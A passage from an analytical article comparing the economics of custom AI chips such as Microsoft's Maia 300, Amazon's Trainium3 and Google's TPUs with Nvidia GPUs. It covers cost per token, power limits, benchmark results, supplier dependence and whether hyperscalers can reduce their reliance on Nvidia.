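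A 40% annual gain in tokens per dollar may be realistic. Haranas reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman said the company's Vera Rubin systems have 2.5 times the inference performance of its GB300 systems. Rubin could therefore cost 1.8 times as much to own and run as GB300 and still produce 40% more tokens per dollar. Nvidia may not manage such a large step every year.

The late chip is still worth deploying in this example. The company has already spent the $2 billion, and every GPU the chips replace saves $5,000, so deploying 300,000 chips reduces the loss from $2 billion to $1.1 billion. A company's decision to deploy its own chip is therefore weak evidence that the programme was a good investment.

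Obsolescence also affects bought GPUs. If the operator replaced both chips after three years instead of five, the cost per million tokens, excluding design costs, would rise to 12.8 cents for the custom chip and 19.6 cents for the GPU. The GPU loses more value each year because it is more expensive, though it should be easier to resell. Five years is a reasonable assumption for both, since Amazon expects chips and servers to last five to six years and Microsoft expects Maia 200 to last four or five.

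### Cheap electricity and scarce power

Running all year at full power, a Maia 300 and its share of the rack would use

1.74 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = about $1,200

of electricity, or 3 to 4% of the price of a B200. If Microsoft's claimed 40% efficiency lead holds, a GPU system would use about $490 more electricity a year for the same output. Across 300,000 chips and five years, that adds up to about $730 million, which would help with the design cost but wouldn't cover it.

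Efficiency matters much more when the power supply is fixed. One megawatt is enough for 575 of the custom chips in the example or 333 of the GPUs. The electricity bill is about $700,000 a year either way, but the custom chips produce 51 trillion tokens a year and the GPUs 37 trillion. If tokens sell for 20 cents per million, the extra 14 trillion are worth $2.8 million, or about $4,900 per custom chip, which is ten times the $490 saved on electricity.

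This works only if customers want the extra tokens and power is what limits the operator. Amazon's account of its own business supports both. AWS added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, and it still had demand it couldn't serve. Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate also calls the US and Europe "energy-constrained" in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*.

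Memory or manufacturing capacity could run short before power does. An operator who can't get enough chips should want the most tokens per chip, which favours the GPU in the example.

### Performance per dollar, claimed and tested

Microsoft claims 30% better performance per dollar for Maia 200, but its launch post doesn't name the hardware or models behind that claim. Rani Borkar, who heads Azure's hardware, told Reuters that Maia 300 delivers more "for every watt, every dollar", but didn't give a per-dollar figure.

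Amazon claimed in 2025 that Trainium2 had 30 to 40% better price-performance than the GPU systems then generally available. In its 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon put that advantage at about 30% and said Trainium3 is 30 to 40% better than Trainium2. Multiplying the newer figures gives Trainium3 1.7 to 1.8 times the price-performance of the GPUs that competed with Trainium2, but doesn't show how it compares with newer GPUs.

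A customer's price-performance also depends on the rent Amazon charges. Amazon could make Trainium look better by accepting a lower profit on it than on GPUs. For a company that owns the chip, the relevant figure is output per dollar the company itself spends.

TechTarget expects TPU 8i to lower costs, and Google claims doubled performance per watt. But neither TechTarget nor ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) gives a figure for performance per dollar, which can differ widely from performance per watt. In the example, power is 15% of the custom chip's yearly cost, so halving power use with no change in output would make tokens only 8% cheaper. Doubling output at the same power and price would make them 50% cheaper.

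Tests by SemiAnalysis give better evidence for Amazon and Google. Chen and colleagues report that in its AgentX test, which replays real coding-agent sessions, Trainium3 beat every accelerator except Vera Rubin in performance per dollar of total cost at all the response speeds tested. According to EconoTimes, Trainium3 produced up to 2.28 times as much output per dollar as GB300 on GLM-5.2/5.3, a model with 744 billion weights. Its output was only 4% higher, so nearly all of the advantage came from its lower hourly cost.

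The low price is only part of the explanation. Trainium3 also matches GB300's output, which is impressive given that it has about 60% of the memory bandwidth and a sixth of the peak FP4 arithmetic. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to circuits that keep the memory busy even when the chip moves data in small pieces. However, at peak performance, one in ten Trainium3 replies took more than 4.5 seconds to begin, compared with 1.8 seconds on GB300.

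Google's results depend on the model and the number format. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, tested Ironwood, the generation before TPU 8i, on four models:

| Model | Ironwood's tokens per dollar |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2 to 2.7 times B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8; behind Nvidia's 4-bit version |
| Qwen3.5 | Ahead of GB300 in FP8; level with GB300 in FP4 |
| Kimi K3 | Competitive with GB300; 1.15 to 2.5 times GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
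| Muse Spark Open | Competitive, though its developers designed the model for GPUs |

These figures use the cost to outside customers, which presumably includes a profit for Google, so Google's own cost per token should be lower. The GLM result also depends on how much accuracy a user will give up, because Nvidia's 4-bit version was cheaper but less accurate. Maia has no comparable outside result, so Microsoft is the only source for its 30% figure.

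### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia argues that buyers should look at total cost instead of the price of the chip. In 2024, its founder, Jensen Huang, said that a competitor's chip wouldn't be cheap enough even if it were free.

The example shows when this could be true. If the custom chip and its equipment cost nothing, the operator would still pay $3,000 a year for power and operation, a fifth of the GPU's total, so the free chip would be worse only if it were so weak that it produced less than a fifth of the GPU's tokens. But if power is fixed and tokens sell for 20 cents per million, a free chip is worse once it produces less than about 55% of the GPU's tokens per megawatt, because it takes up power that could earn more with a GPU. Scarce power therefore favors whichever chip is more efficient, and Nvidia can use the same argument as Microsoft.

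Nvidia also emphasises flexibility, and calls Vera Rubin "the most versatile and advanced computing platform ever built". Dekate says Nvidia designs for many kinds of customers and data centres, while Google designs TPUs mainly for itself and for experts who understand them. In the example, the GPU's flexibility kept it busy when the custom chip stood idle. That flexibility is worth less to a company whose own products can fill its inference chips all day.

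Releasing new chips every year is probably Nvidia's best response to custom chips. Ironwood and Trainium3 did well mainly against Blackwell GPUs, and Rubin was the only accelerator that Trainium3 didn't beat across the whole range. Jalapeño's published results have the same weakness, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* (2026). Dekate says that specialised chips will always outperform general ones, but Rubin's result suggests that a newer general chip can offset that advantage.

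Huang also complained on a podcast that rivals weren't publishing results on InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark, and Google published some about six months later. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici report that Nvidia then had engineers and AI agents working nights and weekends on its software. In Nvidia's first new GB300 result on Qwen3.5, Google's Ironwood still produced 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar over most of the range, even though the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and Ironwood used 8-bit ones. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici think Nvidia could regain a slight lead with 4-bit numbers after more tuning.

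Nvidia could also lower its prices. If it received the whole $50,000 for the GPU in the example, its production cost at a 74.8% gross margin would be about $12,600. Cutting the price by a third would cancel the net gain from 300,000 custom chips and still leave Nvidia with a gross margin of 62%. Nvidia has had little reason to cut prices so far, since its revenue doubled in a year. It expects its gross margin to slip only to 71 or 72% next quarter.

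## Whether custom chips reduce dependence on Nvidia

McCallion writes that with Maia, Microsoft is leaving Nvidia's ecosystem for at least some of its AI systems. The Straits Times says more cautiously that the plan could reduce Microsoft's reliance on Nvidia. Reducing reliance could mean buying fewer Nvidia chips, buying a smaller share of all chips from Nvidia, or being able to refuse Nvidia's terms, and a company can achieve one of these without the others.

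In particular, a smaller share doesn't mean fewer chips if total purchases are growing:

Nvidia purchases next year ÷ Nvidia purchases this year = growth in total purchases × (new share ÷ old share)

A company that doubles its total chip purchases and cuts Nvidia's share of them from 80% to 50% still buys 25% more from Nvidia. On Nvidia's August earnings call, finance chief Colette Kress said the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending should rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). If their chip purchases grow at the same rate, Nvidia's share would have to fall by almost two-fifths in one year just to keep their spending on Nvidia chips flat.

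### What the four companies are buying

Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers are still rising quickly. Growth figures from secwatch.observer imply that these customers spent about 70% more in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier, for a total of $60.1 billion. Newer systems cost more, so the number of chips probably grew less. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers put it into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell.

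| | Nvidia hardware | Own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Vera Rubin shipping to Azure | 300,000 to a million Maia 300s in 2027 |
| Google | Vera Rubin shipping to Google Cloud | Up to a million TPUs for Anthropic alone |
| Amazon | 2 million more GPUs by about July 2028 | Perhaps 1.25 million chips a year |
| OpenAI | About 12 GW, existing and planned, through 2030 | 10 GW by the end of 2029 |

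OpenAI's purchases from Nvidia can grow even as Nvidia's share of its computing falls. If the two programmes in the table made up all of OpenAI's computing, Nvidia's share would drop to about 55%, and including OpenAI's 2025 agreement to use 6 GW of AMD GPUs would lower it to 43%. OpenAI would still use far more Nvidia hardware than it does today.

Amazon's dependence on Nvidia looks greater when measured by memory bandwidth than by number of chips. By the earlier estimates of a million GPUs and 1.25 million other chips a year, Nvidia would supply about 44% of the accelerators Amazon installs. But a Rubin GPU has more than four times the memory bandwidth of a Trainium3, so if all the GPUs were Rubins and all the other chips were Trainium3s, Nvidia would supply nearly 80% of the new bandwidth. If the GPUs were GB300s instead, Nvidia would supply 57%.

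Of the four companies, Google probably depends least on Nvidia for its own work, because it trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs. It buys GPUs largely for cloud customers.

Microsoft still ran most of its inference on Nvidia GPUs in October, according to Sina Finance, so any large fall in Nvidia's share has yet to happen. Nvidia puts its potential revenue at $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, including processors and networking. On that basis, the 0.6 to 2.1 GW that Microsoft would need for Maia 300 in 2027 could displace between $25 billion and $84 billion of Nvidia equipment. That is 3 to 11% of the roughly $740 billion in revenue that Nvidia's forecasts imply for the financial year ending in January 2028. Nvidia might not lose that revenue, because it expects to have more orders than it can fill and could sell the same systems to other customers.

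Hyperscalers also depend on Nvidia indirectly. Nvidia said in August that they were buying capacity from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs. Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion contract with one neocloud, Nebius, in September 2025. Nvidia counts the GPUs for such contracts as sales to the neocloud, so a fall in its direct sales to Microsoft wouldn't prove that Microsoft was using fewer GPUs.

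### Why GPUs would stay in Microsoft's data centres

Even if Maia handled all the inference for Microsoft's own products, Microsoft would still need other hardware to train its MAI models, since it reportedly dropped its own training chip in 2024.

Azure's customers also want GPUs. Many have programs that use CUDA, and if they rent Nvidia hardware, they can move to another cloud without rewriting much. Microsoft can choose the chip that runs Copilot, but if it stopped renting out GPUs, customers could take their work elsewhere. The neoclouds would have room for some of them, since Nvidia expects total neocloud capacity to grow from about 3 GW to 8 GW during 2026.

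Anthropic is one such customer. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure (Fortune, *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand*, 2025), and the companies said Nvidia systems would power it. At the same time, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Nvidia was therefore helping to fund a customer whose purchases keep Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centers.

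Suppose, hypothetically, that Microsoft buys only Nvidia GPUs as accelerators, with 40% for its own inference, 20% for training and 40% for customers. If Maia took over all of Microsoft's own inference, Nvidia's share of purchases would fall to 60%. But Microsoft would still buy more GPUs than before if its total purchases grew by more than two-thirds. Nvidia expects spending by the largest hyperscalers to grow by about two-thirds in 2027 alone.

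### Suppliers that custom chips don't replace

A company that designs its own chip must deal directly with suppliers that Nvidia would otherwise handle, and Nvidia is often a bigger customer of those suppliers.

| What the chips need | Suppliers | Custom programmes that use them | Does Nvidia compete for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and packaging | TSMC | All four | Yes |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | All four | Yes |
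| Help with chip design | Broadcom | Google, OpenAI | Hardly |
| Help with chip design | MediaTek | Google | Hardly |
| Help with chip design | Marvell, Alchip | Amazon; Microsoft has also used Marvell | Hardly |

TSMC also makes Nvidia's main processors. Microsoft has avoided some direct competition with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity by using TSMC's 2-nanometre process for Maia 300's compute chiplets, since Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process. But Reuters reports that Maia 300's other chiplets, such as those that move data off the processor, use a cheaper 3-nanometre process. All these chips also need advanced packaging to join the processor to its memory. Samsung and Intel make advanced chips too, but moving a finished design to another manufacturer means redoing much of the engineering.

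Memory may be a tighter limit. *MS, 엔비디아 의존 줄인다⋯자체 AI 칩 '마이아 300' 공개* (정, 2026) reports that each Maia 300 has eight stacks of HBM4. Each Rubin GPU also has eight, so a million Maia 300s would use as many stacks as a million Rubins. If memory limits production, Maia gives Microsoft more chips but leaves the world's total about the same. The world's decode capacity may even fall slightly, because Rubin gets about 25% more bandwidth from its eight stacks.

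Nvidia can also place much larger orders. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, which equals more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate. At the earlier estimate of $4,350 per chip, the HBM for a million Maia 300s would cost about $4.4 billion, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's commitments, which cover much more than memory. In August, Kress described memory prices as extreme and still rising. If HBM became 50% more expensive, Microsoft would pay about $2.2 billion more for the million chips, which is more than the design cost assumed in the earlier example.

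Custom chips create a new dependence on design partners, which a company that buys GPUs doesn't need. Broadcom helps turn both Google's and OpenAI's designs into chips that TSMC can make. Google has looked for an alternative to Broadcom. The Information reported in March 2025 that Google was preparing to work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, partly because MediaTek charged less per chip. Amazon's Annapurna does much of its own design work but has also used Marvell, an American company, and Taiwan's Alchip.

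Microsoft's current arrangement is less clear. In December 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft was discussing future chips with Broadcom and might move business to it from Marvell. If Microsoft switched, Broadcom would be involved in three of the four programmes.

Nvidia has found a way to earn money from custom chips. Its NVLink Fusion programme lets other designers connect their chips with Nvidia's scale-up network technology. MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip joined in 2025, and Amazon said in December 2025 that Trainium4 would support it. Amazon could then put Trainium4 and Nvidia GPUs in the same kind of rack. If Amazon used the technology widely, it would buy fewer GPUs from Nvidia but more networking.

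Custom chips protect the industry against a mistake by Nvidia, but do little to protect it against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, because TSMC makes them as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Having four custom programmes does spread the risk of a bad design. Suppose each has a 20% chance of a year's delay from its own engineering problems, and these problems are independent. The chance that all four are late is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. But if there is a 3% chance that something stops production at TSMC for a year, that would delay all four programmes and Nvidia's GPUs. These percentages are made up, but the shared risk would still be larger even if it were a tenth as likely.

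### Refusing Nvidia's terms

A buyer can refuse a high price if it has an alternative. In the earlier cost example, a $50,000 GPU does the work of 1.25 custom chips, which together cost $10,000 a year to own and run. Powering and operating the GPU costs $5,000 a year, so a company that has already paid to design a working custom chip shouldn't pay more than $5,000 a year for the GPU itself, or $25,000 over five years.

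The company can hold out for $25,000 only if it can get more custom chips. If it needs 500,000 accelerators and TSMC can make only 300,000 of its custom chips, it has to buy the other 200,000 as GPUs at whatever price the seller asks. Shortages at TSMC and the memory makers therefore make a custom chip less useful in bargaining, and those shortages are now severe. In August, customers' forecasts apparently implied that Nvidia's sales would double in its next financial year, but Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because supply was limited, which would leave about 15% of demand unmet. Kerravala reports that Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to about 75%.

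Nvidia is also becoming less dependent on the hyperscalers. Its sales to other data-centre customers almost tripled in a year, and the hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56%. The real change is smaller, because some of those other customers are neoclouds that rent to hyperscalers. Hyperscalers have less bargaining power when they threaten to buy elsewhere if other customers are waiting for Nvidia's chips.

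Nvidia has been able to raise prices in these conditions. According to FactSet, Nvidia told investors in August that price increases it had already agreed would take effect in the first quarter of its next financial year. Rising memory costs explain at least part of the increases, but Nvidia would find it harder to pass those costs on if its products were easy to replace.

There is some evidence, however, that custom chips give Nvidia's customers bargaining power. Nvidia gave certain large customers with strong credit more time to pay, though it didn't connect this with their custom chips. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware because it could credibly threaten to use Google's TPUs. If that is right, custom chips can save a company a lot of money even if it hasn't installed any and doesn't own the design.

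OpenAI has since become more closely tied to Nvidia in other ways. Nvidia has secured land and power at a site in Portsmouth, Ohio, that will host only Nvidia hardware, so OpenAI can't install Jalapeño there. OpenAI will use the first 4.25 GW, which is over a third of its 12 GW of Nvidia computing. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* puts Nvidia's credit support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio at up to $105 billion. However good Jalapeño is, OpenAI can't easily reject Nvidia's terms while it needs Nvidia's backing to finance a data centre.

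Google is in the strongest position of the four, because it could stop buying GPUs and still train and run its own models. It would lose some cloud business, but it could offer TPUs to many of the affected customers. Amazon's Trainium can also both train and run models, and it has large customers. Yet Amazon still agreed to take 2 million more GPUs, so it seems to value Trainium more as an addition to GPUs than as a replacement for them.

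When Microsoft announced its first chips in 2023, it said they would supplement products from industry partners to help meet demand. Making Maia the primary system for its own inference is a more ambitious goal. But Business Standard lists both short supply and high cost among the reasons companies want alternatives to Nvidia, and a company that can't get enough GPUs will use its own chips alongside them.

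In 2027, Maia therefore seems more likely to mainly add capacity for Microsoft than to make it independent of Nvidia. This could change when GPUs become easier to get, which Nvidia doesn't expect before the end of January 2028. If Maia 300 works well by then and Microsoft can order more of the chips, it will be able to choose them over available GPUs for its own inference. It would still need GPUs from Nvidia or another maker, such as AMD, for training and for many of Azure's customers.
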